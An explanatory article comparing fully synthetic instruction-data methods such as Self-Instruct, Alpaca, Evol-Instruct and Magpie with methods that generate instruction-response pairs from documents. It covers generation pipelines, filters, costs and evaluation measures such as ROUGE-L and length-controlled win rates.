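# Self-Instruct and other fully synthetic instruction data, compared with data generated from documents

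## Instruction data and the two ways to generate it

Instruction data consists of requests paired with the answers a language model should give. Developers use these pairs to turn a model that has only learned to predict text into one that does what a user asks, a step called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. People wrote the early collections largely by hand, but models now write most of the pairs. A model can invent both the request and the answer, an approach that Self-Instruct made standard in 2022, or it can build the pair from a human-written document.

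### What instruction tuning changes

A base model has been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, points out that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions. A base model may continue a request with another request, because that is a plausible continuation. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's GPT-3 might begin writing similar phrases instead of an explanation (Fortune, 2022). *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that continues a prompt for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe. In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) read GPT-3's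 responses to task descriptions and found mostly irrelevant, repetitive text that ran on past any sensible stopping point.

An instruction-answer pair shows the model the behaviour it lacks. Wang and colleagues divide each example into an instruction, an optional input and an output. "Write an essay about school safety" needs no input, but the same task can also take the form "write an essay about the following topic", with "school safety" as the input. A template then marks where the user's text begins, where the reply begins and where the reply ends. With *k* pairs, tuning adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

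(1/*k*) Σ −log *p*θ(answer | instruction),

which is the average improbability of the right answer, given its instruction. The model is still predicting tokens, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. That is a convention, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) tests alternatives to it by training 525 models with different weights on prompt and response.

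Tuning a base model to follow instructions takes surprisingly little data. Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, on 1,030 carefully chosen pairs of instructions and answers, then tuned a second copy on the answers alone. A judge model preferred the second copy's responses to the first's 43.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the untuned model, where 50% would mean equal quality. Even a copy tuned only to write poems from their titles won about 23% of the time, and it gave ordinary answers to requests unrelated to poetry. The base model seems to have largely learned how to map requests to answers before tuning starts. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly describes InstructGPT's training as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Since tuning on poems alone can lift a model well above its untuned state, beating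 the base model is weak evidence that a dataset is good, and comparing datasets with each other is more informative.

Base models are also more likely now to have been trained on instruction data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no template and used another model to judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, and DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining included question-and-answer text. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), a growing number of mainstream models now receive some instruction data in a stage before instruction tuning. An experimenter who starts from such a model is adding to instruction data that only the developer has seen.

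### Why human-written data is costly and skewed

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, to write example answers. The resulting set covered about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and others submitted by OpenAI's customers. Few research groups have customers who can supply prompts, and the labour is expensive. Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, estimated that human annotation cost $0.50 to $1.00 per example, while a model could generate one for one or two cents. The gap has not closed since then. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate $1.30 for a human-annotated example and one to two cents for a synthetic one, though their figures are for preference data, in which each example contains two answers and a label for the better one.

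Synthetic examples are cheaper than human ones, but they are not equivalent. Banerjee and colleagues compared the two at matched budgets on a general helpfulness task. Most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which performance leveled off. Human data did little at those budgets, but at $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models tested. They attribute the plateau to the quality of the synthetic data, all of which came from a single small generator.

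Rewriting existing research datasets as instructions is one way to save money, but it causes much of the skew, because researchers in language processing have long favoured tasks with short, easily scored answers, such as classification. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent and found that 45.6% were for free generation of text and only 3.5% for classification. They also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of converted research tasks. Human raters preferred the resulting models to one tuned on the contractors' answers less than 30% of the time.

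Asking people to invent new tasks does not fully solve the problem. Wang and colleagues observe that people tend to suggest popular research tasks, and Honovich and colleagues, citing earlier studies of annotation, argue that crowd workers take predictable shortcuts. Both groups were making a case for machine-written data, and their remarks about human creativity are weaker evidence than the cost figures and the usage statistics.

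### Four questions to ask of any method

In fully synthetic generation, the model supplies the content of both instruction and answer, with no source document. In corpus-grounded generation, a document from outside the model supplies the content of the instruction, the answer or both. Real methods mix the two approaches, so four questions describe a method more usefully than either label: where the content of the instruction comes from, where the content of the answer comes from, which model generates the data, and what filters the result.

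*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses a corpus-grounded method to turn web documents into more than a billion instruction-response pairs, but the documents are only one of several sources. The requests follow templates that a model derived from about 18 million queries by real users. The table compares this dataset with three others.

| Dataset | Content of the instruction | Content of the answer | Generator | Filter |
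|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT demonstrations | Customers and contractors | Contractors | None | Removal of similar prompts and personal data |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3, prompted with examples from a pool that began with 175 human-written tasks | GPT-3 | GPT-3, which is also the student | Rules on word overlap, keywords, length and format |
| Unnatural Instructions | An aligned OpenAI model, prompted with 15 human-written examples, three at a time | The same model | The same model, which is not the student | Rules on format and duplicates |
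| FineInstructions | User-query templates, filled in from a web document | The web document; at least 80% of the answer is excerpt | Small Llama models trained on the output of a 70-billion-parameter Llama | A judge model that keeps pairs scoring 4 or 5 out of 5 |

The generator column covers both self-training and distillation, and the difference matters for interpreting many later results. Wang and colleagues used self-training. They trained GPT-3 on its own output, so the generator was also the student (the model that learns from the data), and no stronger model contributed. Honovich and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on text from a different model that had already been through instruction tuning. This is distillation, in which the student can pick up habits and knowledge that it could not have produced itself.

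Wang and colleagues also kept their instructions and inputs, had a newer InstructGPT model rewrite all the answers, and trained GPT-3 again. In human ratings, the new version beat the old one by 10%. The tasks were identical, so the gain came from using a better model to write the answers. If a corpus-grounded dataset from a strong generator beats a fully synthetic one from a weak generator, the difference in generators may therefore explain the entire gain.

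Even "fully synthetic" data depends on human text. People write the seed tasks, the few examples that start the generator off. People also wrote most of the generator's pretraining text, and *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) stresses that the vast majority of them were not paid for it. The generator behind *Unnatural Instructions* had also been trained on the work of OpenAI's human labellers. A document adds a particular piece of human text that the model has in front of it as it writes. Without one, the generator depends on what its parameters have retained, which probably favours whatever was common in its training. Wang and colleagues warned that the gains from their own method might be concentrated on tasks that appear often in pretraining text, and that the method might be brittle on unusual ones.

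### One topic, two pairs

Suppose the topic is seed libraries, which lend seeds for planting. A fully synthetic generator might write the instruction "Explain how a seed library works" and the answer "Members borrow seeds in spring, grow the plants and bring back some of the seeds they harvest. This preserves local varieties and saves money."

Now suppose the generator first receives a passage from one library's rules: "Members may borrow six packets each spring and must return seed by 30 November. We take back beans and tomatoes but not squash, which crosses with neighbouring plants, so its saved seed rarely grows true." From this it might write the instruction "Why would a seed library accept bean seed but refuse squash?" and the answer "Squash crosses with neighbouring plants, so seed saved from it rarely produces the same variety."

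The answer from memory would suit almost any seed library, while the answer from the passage gives a reason and responds to a question someone might ask after trying to return squash seed. A person or a judge model can also check the second answer against the passage, whereas checking the first answer's claim that seed libraries save their members money takes outside knowledge or a search.

The example overstates the advantages of documents in some respects. An answer supported by a passage can still be false, so if the library is wrong about squash, the student learns the error. A strong generator, prompted for a difficult question about saving seed, might well have produced one about squash without the passage. Generating questions from passages can also produce ones that make no sense without the passage, such as "By what date must members return seed?" Patel and colleagues found this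 fault in earlier document-based datasets, which included a question about which club Helen likes.

### How researchers score the results

ROUGE-L, which Lin devised in *ROUGE* for grading summaries, measures how closely a text matches a reference text. It finds the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order, allowing gaps. Dividing the length of that sequence by the length of the reference gives recall, dividing it by the length of the candidate gives precision, and ROUGE-L combines the two. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", Lin scores "police kill the gunman" at 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" at 0.5. "Police killed the hostage" would also score 0.75, because ROUGE-L measures shared words and their order, not truth. Wang and colleagues admitted a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. They also used ROUGE-L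 to grade trained models against reference answers. On a test set of 119 unseen research tasks, GPT-3 rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100 after training on data it had generated.

Exact-answer tests avoid the problem of wording. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems written by people, with about 1,000 reserved for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A response counts as correct if its final number is right, even if the reasoning is flawed. The results of such tests are hard to dispute, but the tests cover only tasks that have one right answer, and most requests from OpenAI's customers were not of that kind.

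For open-ended requests, researchers mostly report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to that of a fixed reference model. AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the reference and the judge. Its win rate is the average probability that the judge assigns to preferring the tested model's answer. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the reference model. The 43.3% that Hewitt and colleagues report was measured against another small tuned model, and it would be far lower against GPT-4 Turbo.

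Judges also tend to favour long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, raised one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it to be detailed instead of concise. To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the reference answer, and how difficult the instruction is. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of the result if both answers had been equally long. With this control, the same model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. When a study reports both win rates, the length-controlled one deserves more weight.

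Arena-Hard works in a similar way with harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, had a model score them for qualities such as specificity and required knowledge, and kept 500 across 250 topics. The judge compares each answer with the reference model's on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. Many of the prompts are technical, so a dataset that improves everyday writing may raise a model's score only a little.

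The first question is whether a student model learns more from instruction-response pairs based on documents than from pairs a model wrote without them, when the generator, the number of pairs and the filter are the same. If it does, the next questions are which tasks benefit and whether either kind of data can replace data that people write and select themselves.

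## How models write instruction data without source documents

A language model given the same request for a new task a thousand times will produce many near-copies. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Magpie* that the variety of synthetic data tends to fall as a dataset grows, and that new instructions often stay too close to the examples in the prompt. Documents ease this problem because each one supplies its own subject. Methods that don't use documents instead vary the prompt's examples, the topic or the imagined user from one request to the next, or rely only on the random choice of each token.

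### Self-Instruct, step by step

Self-Instruct begins with a pool of 175 tasks that Wang and colleagues wrote with their labmates at the University of Washington. Each task has one instruction and one worked example. Twenty-five are classification tasks, where the answer comes from a short, fixed list of labels, and the other 150 are open-ended.

To get new instructions, a program draws eight from the pool: six written by people and two generated earlier by GPT-3. It lists them as Tasks 1 to 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks", then adds "Task 9:" for GPT-3 to complete. An unfinished list suits a base model better than a direct request would. GPT-3 continues the list until it stops on its own, hits the length limit or reaches Task 16, so one call can yield up to seven instructions. Wang and colleagues included the two generated examples to add variety, and the six human-written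 ones presumably keep the list from drifting.

GPT-3 then labels each new instruction as a classification task or not. The prompt contains 31 correctly labeled tasks, 12 of them classification and 19 not, followed by the new instruction. The label determines the order in which GPT-3 writes the rest of the example.

For open-ended tasks, GPT-3 sees worked examples of other tasks, then writes an input followed by an output. This order failed for classification. When GPT-3 had to make up examples for a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences, so almost every example would have had the same label. A model trained on such data could do well on it by ignoring the sentence and always giving that label. Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order for classification tasks, so that GPT-3 first writes the possible labels and then an input to fit each one.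 This reduced the imbalance, but they still list producing balanced labels among the method's difficulties.

In the last step, the ROUGE-L limit of 0.7 filters out instructions worded too much like one already in the pool. Other filters remove very short or very long instructions and those that mention images or graphs, which a text model cannot process. They also remove examples whose output just repeats the input and examples that give different outputs for the same input. No filter checks whether an answer is correct, and in an audit of 200 examples, only 54% were valid in every field.

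The surviving instructions return to the pool and the loop starts again. The loop produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances. An instance is an output together with its input, if it has one, and 35,878 instances needed no input. About a fifth of the instructions were classification tasks. Instructions averaged 16 words and outputs averaged 19. OpenAI charged around $600 for generation, or roughly $7 per 1,000 instances.

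Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same GPT-3 on the resulting data for $338. They varied the format of the training examples, sometimes adding "Task:" before the instruction or "Output:" at the end, so that the tuned model would not depend on any one format.

### One task through the pipeline

GPT-3 generated the instruction "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels" by continuing a numbered list. The possible answers do not form a short list of labels, so this is an open task, and the input comes first. GPT-3 wrote the input *Word = "hello"* and then the correct output, "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2".

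The similarity rule limits which later instructions can join this one in the pool. If GPT-3 writes the same sentence with "consonants" in place of "vowels", eleven of the twelve words match in order, which gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.92, and the program rejects it. The instruction "Count the letters and vowels in this word." describes nearly the same task, but its longest matching sequence with the original is only "and … vowels". It scores 0.2, so the program adds it to the pool. Because the rule rejects repeated tasks only when their wording is similar, the count of 52,445 instructions is an upper limit on the number of distinct tasks.

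Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-3 is more likely to write coding tasks when the prompt contains coding tasks, so a kind of task missing from the 175 seeds is less likely to appear in the pool.

### New seeds, a stronger generator, harder tasks

*Unnatural Instructions*, which appeared in parallel with Self-Instruct, used different seeds and a different generator. Honovich and colleagues arranged 15 examples from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of research tasks, into five fixed sets of three. Their generator was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an aligned model. Given one set of three examples, the model wrote a fourth instruction, along with an input and any constraint on the output, such as that it must be "True" or "False". In a second call, it wrote the answer. The researchers sampled with a lot of randomness in the first call to get unusual tasks, but took the most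 likely token each time in the second, which favours correct answers.

Five prompts produced all 68,478 core examples, so most of the variety must have come from the sampling. A model then reworded each instruction in up to two less formal ways to vary the phrasing. For example, a formal task about labelling recipes "SAVORY" or "SWEET" became a plain question with the recipe inside it. This brought the total to 240,670 examples but added no new tasks. The seeds influenced the wording here too, and several of the instructions that Honovich and colleagues print open with "You are given" or "In this task", like the research tasks in the prompt.

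For Alpaca, a Stanford model from March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues used the 175 seed tasks from Self-Instruct but generated new data with a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Because text-davinci-003 could follow instructions, the prompt could state the requirements for new tasks. The researchers also simplified the pipeline by requesting 20 instructions per call, dropping the classification check and generating one example per instruction. They obtained 52,000 examples for less than $500.

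Alpaca is a case of distillation, because Meta's base model LLaMA 7B was fine-tuned on the outputs of a different model, text-davinci-003. Alpaca reproduced the generator's style, including its short answers, but apparently not all of its knowledge. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca was prone to false statements, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

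Alpaca's instructions were also mostly easy. *WizardLM* (2023) argues that people's instructions have the same fault, because few annotators are experts and hard tasks are tiring to write. Its method, Evol-Instruct, has ChatGPT rewrite Alpaca's 52,000 instructions over four rounds. In each round a random draw selects one of six prompts for each instruction. Five of them make the task harder:

- add a constraint
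- deepen the question
- replace general concepts with specific ones
- require more steps of reasoning
- attach a more complicated input, such as code or structured data

With the sixth, the model writes a new, rarer task in the same domain. "Explain how a seed library works" might become "Explain how a seed library works when members return seed from crops that cross-pollinate."

A rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words, because a dataset full of extremely complex tasks would make the student model worse at ordinary ones. The final dataset keeps the originals and the successful rewrites from every round, so its 250,000 instructions vary in difficulty. Producing it took about 624,000 calls to ChatGPT.

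Evol-Instruct discards a rewrite as failed if ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing, if it copies phrases from the rewriting prompt, or if ChatGPT's answer to it is under 80 words and contains "sorry". The last rule limits the dataset to tasks that ChatGPT will attempt, but it doesn't remove hard tasks that ChatGPT answers confidently and wrongly. Such tasks presumably become more common as the difficulty rises. Another weakness is that experts have to write the rewriting prompts. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a demand for stricter time or memory limits suits programming tasks but makes little sense in ordinary chat. It instead has the model list ways to complicate each instruction, plan a rewrite, carry it out and review the result.

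### Choosing the subject first

Each rewritten task stays close to its original. To cover subjects that the seeds do not suggest, several methods first choose a subject and then write a task about it.

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe a method called Self-Align. They ran Self-Instruct and added a topic-guided version, for which they wrote 20 types of question that a fixed model cannot answer or is likely to get wrong, such as questions that need legal expertise or knowledge of future events. The base model, LLaMA-65B, proposed topics for each type, such as water, and then wrote instructions that combined the type with the topic.

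The same base model writes the answers, with 16 principles and five worked examples in its prompt. Each example has a note on which principles apply, followed by the answer. In one example, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025, and both the note and the answer include the fact that the model's knowledge ends in 2021. Sun and colleagues then trained the model on its answers, without the principles and notes, so that it would behave the same way without a long prompt. The whole process used fewer than 300 lines of human-written text and no previously aligned model.

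Another way to vary the subject is to give the generator a persona, a short description of an imaginary person, and have it write a task that person might set. A beekeeper and a tax lawyer would lead to quite different tasks from the same prompt. *Polypersona* (2025) reports that Persona Hub, a collection from Tencent AI Lab, contains a billion personas curated from web data. The public release is much smaller, with 200,000 personas in the file that *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists. Since the personas come from web data, human text does enter the process, but only as a hint about the subject.

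In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) used Persona Hub to make tasks difficult as well as varied. They kept only complex, specialised personas and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write one instruction from each. GPT-4o then wrote several answers to each instruction, and they kept the one rated highest by a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. The dataset has 30,000 examples. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of its instructions at 7.39 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.65 for a dataset made with Magpie. A version of PiKa made without personas scored 3.11, so the personas seem to account for most of the difference. However, GPT-4o was rating its own instructions, and it may give high ratings to anything that sounds like an expert's question.

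*Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) also allows one question per persona, but uses a single model throughout. The model writes the question and two answers, judges which answer is better, and is then trained on the resulting preferences.

Missing subjects are easier to spot with a taxonomy than with randomly drawn personas. GLAN, a 2024 method from Microsoft, has a model divide human knowledge into fields and disciplines, list the subjects taught in each, draft a syllabus for every subject and write exercises from the syllabus. Other designers start from an existing list. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes Principia, a collection of model-written problems that covers the subjects in a standard classification of mathematics and a catalogue of physics.

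*Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, takes its list of topics from web pages. The pipeline extracts short topic descriptions from Romanian text, filters them, and expands them in two stages. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, then writes both the request and the answer from the topic, without a source passage. Because the pages provide topics but no facts for the answers, the data is fully synthetic as far as accuracy is concerned.

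### Magpie: a prompt that stops before the user's message

Magpie needs no seeds, topics or personas. It uses the template that marks off the turns of a chat. The model receives the markers and messages as one continuous text and predicts what comes next, normally the assistant's answer.

Xu and colleagues give an aligned model only the marker that opens the user's turn. A user's message usually follows that marker, so the model writes one, such as "What material should I use to build a nest?" The program stops generation when the model produces the end-of-message token. It then places the question in a complete template, and the model answers it. Repeating the first step with random sampling yields a new question almost every time.

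The method requires control over the exact text the model receives, which open-weight models allow but most commercial chat services do not. Xu and colleagues applied it to the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-3-Instruct. The smaller model produced 3 million pairs at $0.12 per 1,000, and the larger produced 1 million at $1.10 per 1,000. Nearly all of the cost came from generating answers. On a server with four GPUs, the smaller model wrote its 3 million instructions in about an hour and a half and answered them in 50 hours. These costs are not directly comparable to Self-Instruct's $7 per 1,000, which reflects OpenAI's 2022 prices for a much larger model.

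When the prompt contains only a marker, the variety in the instructions can only come from the model's parameters and random sampling. It is less clear which stage of training is responsible. Instruction tuning usually excludes the user's words from the loss, so it should not directly teach a model to write questions. Xu and colleagues report that Magpie works even on models tuned this way. They suggest that such models keep an "implicit memorization" of the kinds of instruction they saw, but leave testing this to others. Pretraining could also explain the variety, because pretraining data includes vast numbers of questions from web pages. Llama-3's opening marker includes the word "user", which may be enough to cue the model to write one.

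Under either explanation, Magpie draws on text that others have already collected, so people may still have chosen the tasks even though the prompt contains no seeds. Meta tuned Llama-3-Instruct on more than 10 million examples, which it has not published. If Xu and colleagues are right about memorisation, Magpie recovers some of the variety in those examples without reproducing them.

The mix of tasks also depends on the model's tendencies. More than half of the instructions from the 70-billion-parameter model are requests for information, and the next most common types are creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. Xu and colleagues consider this mix close to what people ask chatbots. But few of the instructions involve reasoning, so they had to generate another 150,000 tasks in mathematics, code and reasoning. They did this with a system prompt, which is text placed before the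 conversation to set the model's role. If the system prompt describes a chatbot for mathematics, the model writes user messages about mathematics. The same technique produces questions in Chinese.

Placing the opening marker after a finished answer makes the model write a follow-up question, although the smaller model sometimes wrote as the wrong speaker. *Instruction Mining From Images* (2026) extends the method to models that accept images. The prompt contains an image and an empty user turn, and the model writes a question about the image, so the variety again comes from outside the model.

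### Planning the task and checking its difficulty

Magpie uses very little computation per instruction. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, uses more because it gives the generator two seed instructions and has it reason about them before writing a third. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its final answer. For general requests, the generator lists what the two seeds have in common, plans a new instruction and then writes it. Both seeds come from the same category, such as business or programming, because mixing storytelling with coding can lead to unnatural tasks. For problems with a checkable answer, the generator writes the question, solves it step by step and records the result.

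Yu and colleagues then filter the problems with a test called Answer-Consistency. The model solves each new problem several times, and they keep the problem only if the most common answer matches the recorded one. The comparison is informative because the recorded answer came from the same reasoning that produced the problem, while the later attempts start from the question alone. A mismatch can mean that the recorded answer is wrong or that the problem is too hard for the model. The test doesn't separate these cases, so it probably removes some sound, difficult problems.

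Open-ended requests have no single answer to compare, so they go through a different filter, Rejecting Instruction Preferences. The model answers each instruction several times, a reward model scores the answers, and the instruction gets the lowest of these scores, presumably because a muddled instruction will produce at least one bad answer. Yu and colleagues generated 32 instructions from each pair of seeds and kept the best, which left 5,000. They did not use a single cut-off for the whole dataset because reward scores differ by subject, so a cut-off would have changed the mix of topics.

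For open-ended requests, the student model writes its own answers during training and a reward model ranks them, so this pipeline no longer produces answers to imitate. Yu and colleagues also started with more human material than Self-Instruct, which used 175 seeds in 2022. They used 893 problems from a curated reasoning set and about 4,000 messages that people had sent to a chatbot.

Problems written from a good plan can still be too easy or too hard for a particular student model. Autodata, which Meta published in July 2026, measures difficulty directly. An agent has one model write a problem, has a weak and a strong model attempt it, and has a judge score the attempts. If the answer is checkable, the agent can require that most of the strong model's attempts succeed and most of the weak model's fail. When a problem doesn't meet the agent's requirements, the agent revises the prompt and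 tries again.

Kulikov and colleagues compared this loop with CoT-Self-Instruct, which writes each question in a single pass. The single-pass questions about computer science papers were too easy to distinguish a model with 4 billion parameters, which scored 0.68, from one about a hundred times larger, which scored 0.70. Those about legal documents were too hard, and the smaller model averaged 0.16. The loop corrected both errors but took five to seven rounds per accepted question on average.

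Those two experiments are corpus-grounded because they used the papers and legal documents. A third used no source documents at any stage, since it started from the Principia problems, which a model had written from lists of subjects. Among other recent methods, *DS²-Instruct* (2026) generates data for specialist fields without documents or seeds, and in self-play a model sets its own tasks and learns from the reward for solving them.

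### The case for doing without documents

Advocates' simplest argument for generating instruction data without documents is that it is cheap. The data behind Alpaca cost a few hundred dollars, and Magpie lowered the price of 1,000 examples to about a dollar or less. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says synthetic data has moved from a niche technique to a core part of alignment and has spared developers the need for large groups of annotators. Generating data from documents also reduces the need for annotators, but someone has to gather the documents, and the generator has to process each one before writing.

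Working without source documents also removes the need to license or clean a corpus. *DS²-Instruct* notes that documents in specialist fields are often proprietary or hard to obtain. According to *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), many open web pages go off topic or use phrasing that would make a poor answer, and methods that look for ready-made questions and answers work only on pages that contain them. The paper gives Magpie as an example of a method without these limits.

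The generator's terms or licence can still limit how the data may be used. Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca partly because OpenAI's terms forbade developers to use its models' output to build competing models. Self-training avoids this problem, and using an open-weight generator may too, depending on its licence.

Designers can also ask for any type of task. GPT-3's output for Self-Instruct included a request to describe a favourite video game using only verbs, which few documents would have suggested. In prompt-based generation, as *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the designer specifies the topic, format, audience or task. Kulikov and colleagues add that generated data can cover unusual cases that real corpora underrepresent, but they also say that using documents reduces false statements and increases variety.

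The most ambitious argument for this approach is that a large model was already trained on more text than most research groups could collect, and generating data from it puts that knowledge to use. Persona Hub describes personas as carriers of the world's information, each of which prompts the model for a different part of what it knows. Xu and colleagues take the quality of Magpie's questions as a sign that the model is using abilities it acquired during alignment. Self-Instruct offers the clearest support, since GPT-3 improved after training on its own output, with no new information beyond the seed tasks. If instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to use what it already knows, its data does not need to contain new facts. The argument is weaker when the student is a different model, which may lack the generator's knowledge, and weaker still for facts so rare that the generator never learned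 them reliably.

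## How instruction data is generated from documents

A generator can write about a fact it never learned if its prompt includes a page stating that fact. Methods that use pages this way differ mainly in which half of the question-answer pair the page supplies. With the seed library's rules, for example, a program could use a passage word for word as the answer and have a model guess the question. A model could also draw both the question and the answer from the passage, rewrite the passage as instructed, or use it only to get an idea for a question. This choice determines whether the student model learns the page's mistakes, the generator's, or both.

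### The page as the answer

Instruction backtranslation starts with existing text and has a model generate a request that the text could answer. The name comes from machine translation, where researchers take sentences that people wrote in the target language and have a model produce the matching source sentences, so that the translation system learns from human-written output. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to instructions in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* and called the resulting models Humpback. They assumed that some text on the web would make an excellent answer to some request, and that a model could infer the request.

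"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" starts with the base model LLaMA, 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and responses from Open Assistant, and 502,000 segments of English web pages. Each segment is the text under one heading and is 600 to 3,000 characters long. The paper excludes segments with repetitive sentences or with headings such as "advertisement" or "quick link".

The first step is self-augmentation. The researchers fine-tune LLaMA on the 3,200 pairs in reverse, so that it learns *p*(instruction | answer), and this backward model writes one instruction for each segment. For a passage about the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts, it wrote "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." The method leaves the passage unchanged, but even a true passage can be a doubtful answer if the instruction doesn't quite fit it. In this case, the paragraph on the emerald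 cut never mentions Art Deco and dates the cut's standardisation to the 1940s.

The second step is self-curation. Another copy of LLaMA, tuned on the same 3,200 pairs but this time to write responses to instructions, rates every new pair from 1 to 5. Under the rating prompt, a pair scores 1 if the text contains promotion or navigation links, or describes someone's personal experience in a blog post. It scores 3 if the text is helpful but reads like an excerpt from a web page, and 5 if the text looks as though its author wrote it for that request. The researchers train a new model on the seeds and the best-rated pairs, have it rate all the pairs again, and train once more on the new selection. After two rounds, 41,821 pairs met the strictest threshold, about 8% of the segments.

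Curation is essential to the method. When Li and colleagues trained on the pairs without it, adding more data did not improve the model. Yet LLaMA curated poorly. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and judged 20% of them good. The first rating model selected only 9% of the good pairs, and 44% of its selections were good. The second selected 44% of the good pairs, and 52% of its selections were good. GPT-4, tested for comparison, selected 92% of the good pairs, and 88% of its selections were good. Humpback uses self-training, so it cannot rely on a stronger model for curation, and by this measure nearly half of the selected pairs may be mediocre. The selection still helped, presumably because it removed the worst pages.

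The surviving text also differs in style from a chatbot's replies, even when it comes from a good web page. Li and colleagues therefore tagged each seed pair with "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant" and each web pair with "Answer with knowledge from web search", which lets the model learn from both without confusing them.

### Taking both halves from the page

Some pages already contain questions with answers, so a model only needs to find them. *MAmmoTH2* (2024) builds the WebInstruct dataset from such pages. Its pipeline retrieves relevant documents from a web corpus, extracts question-answer pairs and refines them. It produced 10 million pairs without human annotation. The method only works on pages that already contain a question. In *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues object that this restricts it to a limited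 part of the web. They similarly criticise backtranslation for needing pages with little irrelevant content.

The seed library's rules contain no question, and neither do most pages. In *DoG-Instruct*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write both the instruction and the answer while staying close to the page, which they call instruction wrapping. They argue that even a page without factual errors can make a poor answer, because parts of it may be useless to the person asking and are not always easy to remove. In one of their examples, a document about alien research includes sentences meant to create a tense atmosphere. These don't belong in an answer, but a simple filter would keep them because they are related to the topic. Documents also contain opinions where a user would expect a neutral explanation.

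To train the wrapper, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 produce two kinds of example. For about 300 examples, GPT-4 wrote an instruction and answer from a real document, guided by pairs that the researchers had made by hand. For about 3,000 others, it merged an instruction and answer from Alpaca into an invented document, blurring the boundary between instruction and answer. The invented documents were meant to add variety, because a few dozen handmade examples would not lead to varied instructions. As a result, the wrapper learned what instructions look like mostly from Alpaca, a fully synthetic dataset.

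The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 into a "wrapper" that turns each document back into its instruction-response pair. Some of the invented documents may contain false statements. Chen and colleagues assume this does no harm, because the wrapper learns to change style and will later be given only real documents. They do not test this directly.

The finished wrapper processed 20,000 human-written documents of 500 to 1,000 tokens each, taken from sources such as Wikipedia, court opinions, scientific papers and the how-to site WikiHow. A filter then compared each pair with its document. For a text *s*, which can be the instruction or the answer, the overlap with document *D* is

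overlap(*D*, *s*) = (distinct tokens of *s* that also occur in *D*) / (distinct tokens of *s*).

Each pair's score is the lower of its two overlaps, and the program discards pairs that score below a threshold. The final dataset has 12,426 pairs, about three-quarters of them from Wikipedia and WikiHow. The average overlap for answers is between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the source, so the wrapper changes them only slightly.

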